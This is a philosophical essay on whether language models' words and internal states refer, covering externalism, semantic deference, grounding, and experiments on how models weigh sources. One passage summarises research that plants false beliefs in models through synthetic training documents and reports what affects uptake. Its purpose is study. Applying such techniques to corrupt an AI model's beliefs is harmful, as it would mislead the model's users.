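Many ordinary words also depend on the situation in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other boys his age but false compared with people in general. Earlier uses of "tall" do not settle which comparison a new sentence makes. In human conversation, the speaker's intention usually settles it. When a model produces the sentence, the preceding text may make the comparison clear. Where it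 does not, Green suggests that for many purposes human readers can supply what is missing.

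## Whose usage settles what a model's words refer to?

The word "water" doesn't change its reference from speaker to speaker as "here" does, but its history still involves many speakers and many things. People have used it around rivers, kettles, fish and oxygen, and for different purposes. If a model's words get their reference from such histories, something must determine which of the things in a word's history it refers to. Where groups of speakers use a word differently, something must also determine whose usage counts.

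### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history cannot single out its referent by itself. He argues against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word refers to a thing because of causal and historical links between that thing and a community's use of the word, regardless of anyone's beliefs or intentions. He thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's case for models relies on this view, although they do not explicitly endorse it.

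The argument uses a theory of explanation on which "why P?" is always short for "why P rather than Q?". According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis but José and Maryan do not, and only John had untreated syphilis, then the syphilis explains why he got paresis and they didn't. It explains this because it is a difference between him and them, even though it did not guarantee that he would get paresis.

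A naive externalist can meet this standard for Twin Earth. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth, rather than XYZ, because only H₂O figures in the word's history there. But she cannot explain in the same way why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Oxygen is part of H₂O, so it was present whenever people used the word in front of a river or a glass of water, and it figures in the word's history just as much.

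Ostertag tries several repairs. One is that "water" refers to H₂O because its use traces back to H₂O along a causal chain, but the same chain leads back to oxygen, which was also present when people first named water. Deference to the community doesn't help, because a whole community cannot defer to itself. Deference to chemists looks more promising, since they are disposed to say "water" when H₂O is present, but oxygen is present then too.

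A tighter version of the claim, that chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure samples of H₂O, would distinguish H₂O from oxygen, but it is false. Chemists ask for a glass of drinking water like anyone else, and drinking water is impure. They also talk about water in lecture rooms where there isn't any. Ostertag therefore restricts the claim to what chemists say in purely scientific communications.

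Ostertag gives two reasons why this fails as well. First, lay speakers would have to defer to what chemists say in the laboratory rather than at lunch, and a theory that does without beliefs and discriminating abilities can hardly explain how they do so. Second, scientific usage varies with the chemist's purpose, which Ostertag shows with an example from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. A chemist who asks for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature wants something that is mostly H₂O, with roughly the usual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element that differ in mass). If she were studying reaction rates that depend on isotopes, her colleagues would interpret the request differently. Ostertag concludes that even among chemists "water" does not refer to a single chemical kind.

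Weisberg's example defeats the last repair but doesn't make the original question any harder. The chemist's purpose affects which samples of H₂O will do, but no purpose of hers would lead her colleagues to bring a cylinder of oxygen. So something about their usage distinguishes water from oxygen, even if it isn't a habit of saying "water" only near pure samples.

A naive externalist might instead reject the theory of explanation. She could say that she was asked why "water" refers to H₂O, and that her answer need not address every alternative. Ostertag replies that citing the word's history no longer explains anything once everyone knows that this history also leads back to oxygen. The reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on treating every "why" question as a comparison.

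### A problem for every causal theory

This difficulty also arises for human speakers, and philosophers of language call it the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as". Someone who names a sample of water is in causal contact with a liquid, a compound, some oxygen and a particular puddle at once, and something has to settle which of these she is naming. Kripke's condition does not settle it, because a child who intends to use "water" as her parents do will be talking about oxygen if they were.

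Putnam's own account does better because it excludes oxygen. For Putnam, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what the community has called "water", and the liquid in the glass is not oxygen. But this relies on people having a liquid in mind, or at least on how they sort things, so it is no longer naive externalism.

However, the model need not do the sorting itself. Luke, who learned "Peano" from one false sentence, did nothing to make the name refer to a man rather than the man's beard, because earlier speakers had already settled that. A model could inherit "water" in the same way, from a history that includes people's beliefs and classifications. Ostertag's argument shows that reference requires more than a causal link to a substance, but it does not show that each new user must supply the rest. He comes close to granting this, since he accepts that nothing in principle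 stops models' outputs from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if deference is not essential to reference. He doubts that either is the case, which returns the dispute to the example of Alfred the anarchist.

### Muhammad, berries and planets

Inheriting a settled reference is straightforward only if the earlier speakers agreed in their usage, and the millions of people who wrote a model's training text did not. Their usage differs in at least these ways:

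- *Shared names.* Millions of people are called Muhammad.
- *Lay and technical usage.* In a kitchen, strawberries are berries and bananas are not. Botanists say the opposite, because they define a berry as a fleshy fruit that develops from a single ovary.
- *Regional usage.* "Football" names different games in Britain and Canada.
- *Change over time.* Astronomers counted Pluto as a planet until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes it.

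Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, and that what its words refer to may often be indeterminate as a result. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

Lay speakers and botanists share the word "elm", and a lay speaker who calls a beech an elm is wrong. Putnam's division of linguistic labour accounts for this case, but it does not settle how to treat "berry". A cook who puts strawberries in a berry tart has made no mistake, and she probably wouldn't defer to a botanist who objected to the name. She and the botanist seem to use "berry" in two senses, each with its own standard of correctness.

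How often a use occurs does not show whether it is a mistake or a separate sense of the word. Suppose a body of text contains thousands of complaints about arthritis in the thigh and thousands of recipes that call strawberries berries, both contrary to specialist usage. If Burge is right, the patients are misusing a word they share with doctors, while the cooks are correctly using a sense of their own. The difference lies partly in how people respond to correction, and a model could learn from those responses where they appear in the text.

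### The dominant source

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a way to select the referent. Their principle, as quoted in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that a system can denote an object if some body of information it took in during training came causally mainly from that object. They combine this with the idea of a mental file, in which a speaker collects what she takes to be information about one thing. As in Evans's account of names, what the file refers to depends on where its contents came from, even if most of them are false.

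Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has no such files, because its vectors do not carry information about the things that names denote. They then consider a version of the principle that leaves out information and uses only the dominant source of the name itself. They say a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", though the name has many bearers. If no bearer is dominant, the name refers to nobody, and if a famous boxer is dominant, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

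This is a good objection to the version that looks only at the name, but it is less effective against the principle as Cappelen and Dever state it, which concerns sets of information. As with "bat", a model can represent "Muhammad" differently in its later layers depending on the surrounding words. What it has learned about the boxer could therefore form one set, with the boxer as its source, and what it has learned about the prophet could form another.

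The customer with the credit score is still a problem, because he probably does not appear in the training text and so is not the source of any information in it. The details in the prompt do come from him, so the principle would have to cover what a model receives in use as well as in training. Cappelen and Dever could accept this, since they say only that a system *can* denote something in the way they describe.

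Mistakes about who did what also pose a problem for the dominant-source account. Suppose whoever wrote Luke's sentence had read about Gödel's proof and mixed up the two names. Luke's only substantial information about "Peano" would then come from what Gödel did, which seems to make Gödel its dominant source. Yet Luke is referring to Peano. Cappelen and Dever also appeal to a causal chain that leads back to the naming of Peano. This gives the right answer, but then the chain determines the referent, rather than the dominant source.

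For general terms, which usage is dominant has to depend on the conversation. If dominance meant only the largest body of usage, the kitchen sense of "berry" would presumably apply everywhere, because far more people write about berries in recipes than in botany papers. A model that told a botany student that bananas are berries would then be saying something false, which can't be right.

### Can a prompt choose the community?

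Researchers can train a model so that its prompt indicates which part of the training text to follow. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and omits the addresses for the rest. Starting a prompt with a real or invented address can then steer what the model writes. A botanical journal's address, for example, might lead the model to use "berry" as botanists do. Ordinary prompts probably have a similar effect, since a question about ovaries and seeds resembles botanical writing more than it resembles a recipe.

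Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's output has only ersatz meaning, so they would say that this only helps readers guess. They can also point to Sita, who was talking about an animal although everything in the situation suggested she meant the cricket bat.

Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can outweigh context, but it leaves open what context can do when there is no such intention. The absence of a competing intention does not show that context is enough to settle what a word refers to. A better reason to think it is enough is that the prompt affects which earlier uses help produce the output. One could check this with a version of Lederman and Mahowald's test for causal sensitivity, which would examine whether the model would have answered the prompt differently if botanists had used "berry" differently in the training text, and whether it would have done so if cooks had.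 If only the change in the botanists' usage would have changed the answer, the word in this answer comes from their usage, however a reader interprets it.

The test will not always give a clear result. Without context, a question such as "Is a strawberry a berry?" fits both kinds of text. A model might also write that berries such as strawberries and bananas are rich in fibre, which matches neither cooks' use of the word nor botanists'. Here it may be indeterminate what "berry" applies to, as Mandelkern and Linzen allow.

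### Learning which definitions to trust

A prompt may select a community, but Putnam's experts also have a special standing within their community. A model would have something similar if training made it learn more from speakers who are reliable about how to use a word. The closest experiment is several years old and used models much weaker than current ones. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with aliases, each a random string of five characters. They wrote six questions about each person, such as when the person was born and what they did. They also wrote definitions stating who an alias stood for, along the lines of "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the model could not know in advance what the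 tags meant.

They then trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, questions and answers about the aliases showed which tag marked correct definitions. In the second, the model saw only correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions.

| Stage | Share of people | Tag | Definition names | Questions in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | A | The right person | Yes |
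| First | 25% | B | The wrong person | Yes |
| Second | 10% | A | The right person | No |
| Second | 10% | B | The right person | No |

The remaining people served as comparisons. Definitions and questions always appeared in separate training examples, so the model could not see a definition while answering.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried tag A. This held on average over 20 runs with different random aliases and groupings, and the gap was larger when the question was who an alias stood for. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each kind of definition.

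Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag was unrelated to whether a definition was correct, it made no difference. When 95% of the definitions tagged A were correct, the model absorbed A's wrong definitions more than B's right ones, even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted those wrong definitions and supported the right ones. The main effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, but it disappeared when the alias came after the person's name in the definition.

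Berglund, Stickland, Balesni and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found something similar in GPT-3. Two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, and examples of 40 of the chatbots at work showed which source was usually right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. Its answers matched the more reliable source 98% of the time when that source was always right, 100% when it was right nine times out of ten, and 92% when it was right three times out of four. When the sources were equally reliable, the model's answers matched the first source 60% of the time.

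The alias experiment is closer to semantic deference than most research on trust in sources, because its definitions specify whom a name refers to and its questions show how other texts use that name. But a source that is right about names also makes true statements, so the experiment cannot separate semantic from epistemic deference. The model may instead have learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not", in which case it was following the content of the definitions and not deferring to anyone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading insightful but do not think it would have predicted their results.

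They also tried to recover the tag of an alias's definition from the model's activations while it answered questions, but could not do so with the usual word order. This is some evidence that the tag affected what the model learned without leaving a record that the model used later. Similarly, Kripke's speaker has forgotten where she heard of Feynman but still refers to him when she uses his name.

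Later work makes it less likely that ordinary markers of authority have the same effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that assert false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, but the choice made no difference to how firmly the models took up the falsehoods. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened uptake on some tests, but clear and consistent repetition mattered more. These results are compatible with those of the 2023 experiments, which trained models on sources that disagreed, because the documents here all agreed. Together, the results suggest that a famous name in a document is not enough, and that a model may need evidence of who is right when sources conflict.

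Models can favour some sources over others when they appear together in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The study concerned facts, but if models treat word usage similarly, a common misuse of a word could outweigh the experts' use of it.

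### Old usage and new

Experts can also change their own usage, as astronomers did with "planet". On one view, their 2006 vote changed what the word applies to, so "Pluto is a planet" was true in 2000 and is false now. On another, which follows Putnam's treatment of gold, astronomers had been talking about the same kind of thing all along and improved their account of it, so the sentence was false in 2000 too. The first view seems more natural, since the astronomers were choosing a definition. On the first view, a model's sentence "Pluto is a planet" is true if its word "planet" comes from the older usage and false if it comes from the newer one. A prompt to continue an astronomy textbook from 1995 would favour the older usage, and a pupil's question about the solar system today would favour the newer.

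To keep the two usages apart, a model needs some information about which texts are old. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that models retain information about when they learned something. They trained a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about aliases, one set after another. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's activations whether an alias came from the first set or the last, with about 90% accuracy on aliases it had not seen. After 30 more passes of training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

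But a model may learn an old text after a newer one. Training the model again on an earlier set moved that set to the recent end of the scale, so the classifier would probably label a 1995 textbook as recent if the model had been trained on it last. Dates, and remarks such as "Pluto, then considered a planet", are probably better guides to which usage a text follows.

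## Do a model's internal states refer, or only its words?

A printed page can contain words that refer to elms without having any thoughts about elms. In Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example, copies of the word "Shakespeare" refer to the poet, although nothing inside the machine represents him. The same could be true of a text-trained model, so someone can accept that its output words inherit their reference from its training text and still deny that the activations behind those words are about anything.

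The explanation of how words inherit reference does not apply to activations. "Elm" refers to elms because each new use of the word continues earlier uses of it. An activation pattern has no earlier users from whom it could inherit reference. Training produces it starting from random numbers, and a second model trained on the same text from different random numbers would normally end up with a different pattern. Researchers may label a pattern "Texas", but the label is their word, so if the pattern itself refers to Texas, something else must connect it to Texas.

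### From "arthritis" to thoughts about arthritis

Burge took a similar step for people, from what a community means by "arthritis" to what a patient believes. A speaker in the dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) states the resulting view that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on the experts we might defer to about our terms. But Burge began with a patient who already had many beliefs and asked what those beliefs were. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's states have any content at all, so applying Burge's argument to models first requires showing that they do.

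Even for people, not everyone accepts that if someone's words refer, their thoughts do too. Evans thought that someone who has merely heard of Feynman can refer to him without having a thought about him. If he was right, a model that is only a consumer of names might produce words that refer without having any internal states that refer.

In another respect, the step is smaller for a model, because a representation need not be a thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in early visual processing that respond to edges. These neurons represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only this kind of representation for models.

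### Experts as instruments

Jerry Fodor proposed in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that experts connect a person's thoughts to elms much as instruments would. He started from the theory that the content of a mental state depends on the information it carries. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, illustrates this with tree rings, which carry information about the tree's age, and the mercury in a thermometer, which carries information about the temperature. Similarly, on this theory, a thought is about bread if bread reliably causes it.

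This simple version has the same problem with error as the red wall illustrated. A crumpled bag seen at night may reliably cause thoughts of cats, but those thoughts are not about bags. Fodor therefore imposed two conditions, which for the concept of a cat are as follows:

- There is a lawful connection between cats and the concept.
- Any other lawful connection, such as the one between crumpled bags and the concept, depends on the connection with cats, and not the other way round.

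If cats did not cause thoughts of cats, crumpled bags would not either. But cats would still cause them if crumpled bags did not.

Putnam's thoughts about elms are a problem for this theory, because he could not tell elms from beeches. Lee's (1995) *Review of Jerry Fodor (1994), "The Elm and the Expert"* reports Fodor's answer that consulting an expert is like doing an experiment. In both cases, a person knowingly puts herself in a situation where she should come to believe something if and only if it is true. Someone who asks a botanist before calling a tree an elm uses the botanist like a thermometer, and her thoughts then vary with the presence of elms. Fodor thought that deference was only a way of finding out about elms, and that Putnam was wrong to make it part of what gives "elm" its meaning.

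Margolis uses the term "sustaining mechanism" for whatever maintains the connection between a concept and its object. A theory of protons can sustain a physicist's concept of a proton. A layperson who knows very little about protons can sustain hers by being prepared to rely on what others know. The beliefs that sustain a concept are not part of it, so the physicist and the layperson can have the same concept. Cappelen and Deutsch also deny that deference is part of meaning, but Fodor, unlike them, uses epistemic deference to explain how a thinker's concept stays connected to the world.

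Fodor was writing about people, but experts could play a similar part for a model during training. Botanists look at trees and write about them, and their writing changes the model's parameters. This contact ends when training ends. If botanists later decided that a certain tree was not an elm, the model's parameters would stay the same.

A stuck thermometer still carries information about the temperature at the moment it stuck. But Fodor's theory requires elms to go on causing the state, at least in suitable conditions. They can do so through the model's users. Suppose a gardener standing under an elm describes its lopsided leaves, and the model's elm state becomes active. The elm has caused the state through the gardener, who need not be an expert because the model learned about elm leaves in training. In one way the model depends on experts less than Putnam did, since it can do some of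 the identifying itself, though it relies entirely on other people to observe the trees.

It is then unclear whether the state is about elms or about the word "elm". In a model that receives only text, elms can activate the state only through text, so if no text activated it, elms would not either. But if every elm died, typing "elm" would still activate it. The connection with elms therefore seems to depend on the connection with the word, whereas Fodor's theory requires the reverse for the state to be about elms.

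The best reply is that the connection with elms does not depend on any particular word. The gardener's description need not contain "elm", and the model might respond in the same way to "*Ulmus*" or to the French "orme". These words look nothing alike, but they name the same tree. Similarly, a person's thought about an elm in front of her depends on light reaching her eyes, but nobody concludes that the thought is about light. If this reply works, Fodor's theory implies that a state is about elms if it responds to many different descriptions of them, and about the word if it responds only to the word.

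### Why a causal link is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than causal connections. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese symbols. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but we can still ask how its vectors connect to anything outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

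Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and images or database entries. These links connect representations only to other representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore focus on referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks they have not solved the problem but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

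The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a state to refer to something:

- The state carries information about the thing through suitable causal relations.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

The second condition is included because every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. A function also makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence, so a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning. In the same way, neurons that detect edges misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

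A model can meet the first condition through its training text, since people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Even word order often follows the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici". Most people's link to enriched uranium is also indirect. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* claims instead that a model trained purely on text has no information about the entities its words seem to concern. This is hard to defend if information requires only a reliable causal connection, because people would have written different things about elms if elms had been different. A critic has a better case for denying that a model meets the second condition.

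### A state selected to predict text

Training keeps a state because it helps the model predict the next token. This suggests that the state's function is to carry information about text. If so, the model's elm state is about the word "elm" and the words that tend to occur near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, concerns only language. But they reply that a model may also fulfil further functions by predicting tokens, and that these can involve the world.

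One argument that a model's internal states refer is that tracking what a text is about may be the best way to predict the text. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that memorised the descriptions would need many more parameters than one that tracked the situation and predicted what people would write about it. Training therefore favours states that track the situation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. The researchers found patterns in its activations that indicated whether each square was empty or belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. When they changed the pattern for one square from the opponent's to that of the player about to move, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

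This shows that learning to predict a record can produce states that track what the record describes. It is weaker evidence about elms, because the moves in a game record completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the record. If a clerk wrote down the wrong square during a real game, the model's state would match the record, not the board. What people have written about elms does not determine the facts about elms in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that general text is much messier than game records, and expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

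Error poses another difficulty. Suppose most writers wrongly said that elms were evergreen. A state that led the model to write "evergreen" would help it predict the text, so training would preserve that state. If the state's only function is to help with prediction, it performs that function and misrepresents nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that its function comes from the usual cases, in which facts about elms explain what people wrote. The state would then be about elms, but would fail to track them even while it helped predict the text. This answer gets weaker as the errors become more common.

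Their more confident argument concerns the later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. In their simplified example, judges choose the answer in each pair with more truth and less falsehood, and training then makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states persist because they help produce true answers, which gives them the function of tracking the facts that make those answers true. The argument does not require the model to be reliable, because a state can have a function that it sometimes fails to carry out.

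Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure gave a model's states content, when models are already impressive without that procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has nothing to do with whether its states have content. Many simple organisms have states with content. This reply seems right, and a small amount of training could in principle change what a state is for.

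The problem that arose with the vault is more serious. Judges can only choose the answers they *think* are true, so training doesn't favour a state that tracks elms over one that tracks what judges believe about elms. Coelho Mollo and Millière can again appeal to the usual cases, since judges who know about elms approve of an answer partly because of how elms are. But the history of selection alone doesn't seem to determine which of the two functions the state has.

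In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still treat the later training stage as the most straightforward case and say that prediction alone may "sometimes" be enough. They add that a model's states might have contents that do not match human concepts. For instance, a state might group elms with other trees that disease has removed from city streets, if that helped prediction. The state would then be about trees rather than the word "elm", but not exactly about elms.

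Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a temperature steady, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. On the selection account, these states would seem to have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't think content requires a mind. But then showing that a model's state is about elms would establish less than many people expect.

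### What a word's neighbours can settle

According to inferential role semantics, the meaning of an expression is its connections with other expressions, such as the inference from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". On this theory, a model's elm state gets its content from its connections to other states, such as those for trees, leaves and timber. Diego Marconi's *Lexical Competence* (1997) distinguishes inferential competence, the ability to connect words with other words, from referential competence, the ability to apply them to things. Putnam had some inferential competence with "elm" but could not have pointed one out. A text-trained model has a great deal of inferential competence with almost every word, but without a camera it cannot point to anything. This inability is no more of an obstacle to reference for the model than it was for Putnam.

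Coelho Mollo and Millière think that inferential role may be enough for a word such as "and", whose meaning is arguably just its role in reasoning. But the connections of "elm" lead only to more representations, as in the Chinese dictionary. The two Oscars on Earth and Twin Earth make the same inferences with "water" but refer to different liquids, so their inferences can't explain the difference in reference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued against every version of inferential role theory. Inferential role alone doesn't seem to make a model's state about elms or about the word "elm". It gives the state a place in a network, and a network with the same structure could be about other things.

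In *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, Søgaard (2025) thinks that the shape of the network can nevertheless help connect it to the world. He compares five positions on whether models have inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (relations between text and the world), then defends a sixth.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
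|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential only | Yes | No | Baggio and Murphy |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's structure matches the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, through links with earlier speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
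| Combined | Yes | Yes, through both structure and links with speakers | Søgaard |

As evidence for the role of structure, Søgaard cites researchers who have matched words' vectors across two languages without using any example translations, and matched language models' vectors with those of image models using very little guidance. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another. But matching two languages doesn't seem to require more than that, because words could relate to one another in similar ways in both. The match with images is better evidence, since image models learn from something other than text.

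He claims this is evidence for weak referential semantics, a relation to some other representation of the world, but not for strong referential semantics, a relation to the world itself. This leaves the question about elms open. Photographs and brain recordings reflect how people see and think about elms, so a model whose states represented people's conception of elms could align with those photographs and recordings just as well as one whose states represented elms themselves.

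Søgaard also objects to the view that only chatbots have referential semantics. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on human feedback changes none of its parameters. Only the trained copy would then refer, although the two copies are identical. If people went on copying both, only the history of each copy would show whether it referred to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd.

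Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if randomly chosen parameters happened to match a trained model's exactly, the resulting model's states would refer to nothing, because it would have no history. Externalists can hardly object to this in principle, since they already accept that Putnam and his double can be identical and refer to different trees. Søgaard's case is still awkward, because the extra training leaves no trace in the model. But he was responding to the 2023 preprint. The later version allows that prediction alone can give some states content, and both copies might then have those states.

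He objects that communicative chains make reference too easy. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have a causal link to everything its training text was about. This may not work against what Mandelkern and Linzen say about words, since a photocopier has learned even less and the words on its copies still refer. But it shows why chains are not enough to make internal states refer. Nothing in such a model has any particular connection with elms, so there is no state that a chain could make into a representation of elms.

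Søgaard concludes that different concepts may connect to the world in different ways, with structure mattering more for colours and chains of speakers more for names. "Elm" could involve both. A model's network might narrow the possibilities to some kind of deciduous tree, and the source of its training text might settle which kind.

Even a state that refers to elms could be part of a larger state about people. The human simulator must represent something like "a viewer would conclude that the diamond is there", and part of that content is about the diamond. A model could likewise have a state that refers to elms and use it only to work out what people would say about them. Establishing that the state refers to elms therefore doesn't settle whether the model represents a given tree as an elm or as something people would call an elm.

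## Does the contrast between truth and human belief dissolve?

Representing a tree as an elm may seem no different from representing it as something people would call an elm. If people's use of "elm" settles which trees the word applies to, a model that has learned that use might appear to be missing nothing. On this view, the contrast between how things are and what people believe dissolves for any word that speakers borrow from one another.

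### The argument for dissolution

A crude argument for this view is that people decide what "elm" means, so whatever they agree to call an elm is one. Putnam's treatment of gold already rules this out, since it allows experts to be wrong. A stronger argument allows that experts make mistakes, and starts from the way a person who cannot recognise elms thinks about them:

1. Someone who cannot recognise elms can think of them as what competent speakers call "elm".
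2. Her thought "this is an elm" is then true of the same trees as a botanist's.
3. A text-trained model can represent elms in the same way.
4. So if a model represents a tree as what competent speakers call "elm", it represents the tree as an elm.
5. If a model represents that competent speakers would apply the word "elm" to a tree, it represents the tree as what they call "elm".
6. So a model that represents what competent speakers would say about a tree represents whether it is an elm.

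The first two premises have defenders. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, describe a standard internalist reply to Putnam. According to this reply, Putnam's readiness to accept correction shows that deferring to experts is part of his own criterion for elms. For him, an elm may be whatever satisfies the criteria that the relevant experts associate with "elm". The third premise is controversial, for the same reasons that people deny that models refer. But the argument is about what follows if models do borrow reference, so it is fair to grant the premise.

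The argument fails at premise 5. "What competent speakers call 'elm'" can mean the kind of tree their word stands for, or the trees they would apply the word to. Premise 4 is plausible only if the phrase means the kind, but premise 5 is true only if it means the trees they would apply the word to, because a botanist can apply "elm" to a tree that doesn't belong to the kind. No single reading makes both premises true. Under the internalist's criterion, too, a tree can be an elm without being called one, since it can satisfy the experts' criteria without any expert noticing. The argument in effect mistakes semantic deference for epistemic deference.

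The argument does work for a few words. Whether a word is rude depends on how speakers would react to it, so if nearly all of them would find it rude, it is rude. A model that could predict those reactions could identify which words are rude. Elms are different because a tree's species does not depend on what anyone thinks it is.

### Three contents

Three contents are easy to confuse here:

- "This is an elm" is about a tree.
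- "Experts would call this an elm" is about experts and a word. It can be true of a tree that no expert has seen.
- "People believe this is an elm" is about what people think. It doesn't concern any particular word, since a French speaker who takes the tree for an "orme" has the same belief, but it does require somebody to have formed a view.

Suppose a park labels a hornbeam "elm". Visitors believe the tree is an elm, although any botanist would say it's a hornbeam. Now suppose an elm has seeded itself on an island that nobody visits. Experts would call it an elm, but nobody believes anything about it. The argument for dissolution relies on what experts would say, which is a better guide to the truth than common belief. A model that only reflected common belief would repeat the park's label.

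The contents also differ in what a thinker can sensibly doubt. Nobody can coherently wonder whether elms are elms, but a botanist can wonder whether her colleagues would recognise a particular elm. Schroeter and Schroeter make a similar point about Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. It seems too obvious to question that Hesperus is Hesperus, but establishing that Hesperus is Phosphorus takes evidence, and they think concepts should reflect this difference. But two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things, as these two do, so someone who thinks the contrast between truth and human belief dissolves could accept the point about doubt. Answering that person requires finding circumstances in which one content is true and the other false.

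### What a sentence means and whether it is true

Two-dimensional semantics is a careful way of doing this. It starts from the idea that the content of a sentence divides possible worlds, or ways things could be, into those in which it is true and those in which it is false. Stalnaker points out in *Assertion Revisited* that the facts determine both what someone says with a sentence and whether what she says is true.

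The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes two ways a sentence about Anand and chess could have been false. Anand could have had a different relation to chess, or our community could have used "chess" only for what we call tennis. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a policeman stops a driver who needs glasses and isn't wearing them. The driver says he has contacts, and the policeman answers that he doesn't care who the driver knows. The policeman has misunderstood the driver's claim, whether or not the claim is true.

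Let S(v, w) be the truth value, in world w, of what sentence S means in world v. If we keep v fixed and vary w, we get the ordinary content of the sentence as people use it in v. If we let both vary together, we get what Stalnaker calls the diagonal proposition:

D(w) = S(w, w).

A sentence's diagonal proposition is true in a world if the sentence, with the meaning it has in that world, is true there. Stalnaker introduced the idea to explain how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative. If Kripke is right about names, the sentence with its actual meaning could not have been false, because both names stand for Venus in every possible world. Yet when Daniels says it to O'Leary, O'Leary can learn that he does not live in a world where people have given the two names to different heavenly bodies. In such a world the sentence would have meant something false, so its diagonal proposition is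 false there too.

In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, David Chalmers reaches a similar structure in a different way, by asking what a thinker should conclude if she accepted a full description of some world as a description of her own. The description must avoid words such as "water", which would give the answer away. If she learned that the liquid in the lakes is XYZ and always has been, she should conclude that water is XYZ. This is compatible with Kripke and Putnam's view that, since water is actually H₂O, it would have been H₂O even if the lakes had been full of something else. Her conclusions about whether "water is XYZ" is true, across all such descriptions, make up what Chalmers calls the sentence's primary intension.

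A sentence's diagonal proposition can differ from its primary intension. The diagonal proposition of "1 + 1 = 2" is false in a world where people use "1" for 3 and "2" for 7, but Chalmers counts the sentence's primary intension as true in every world, because a thinker can work it out without any evidence. He also thinks that the primary intension of "there are no utterances" is true in a world where nobody speaks, even though that world has no utterance to carry a meaning.

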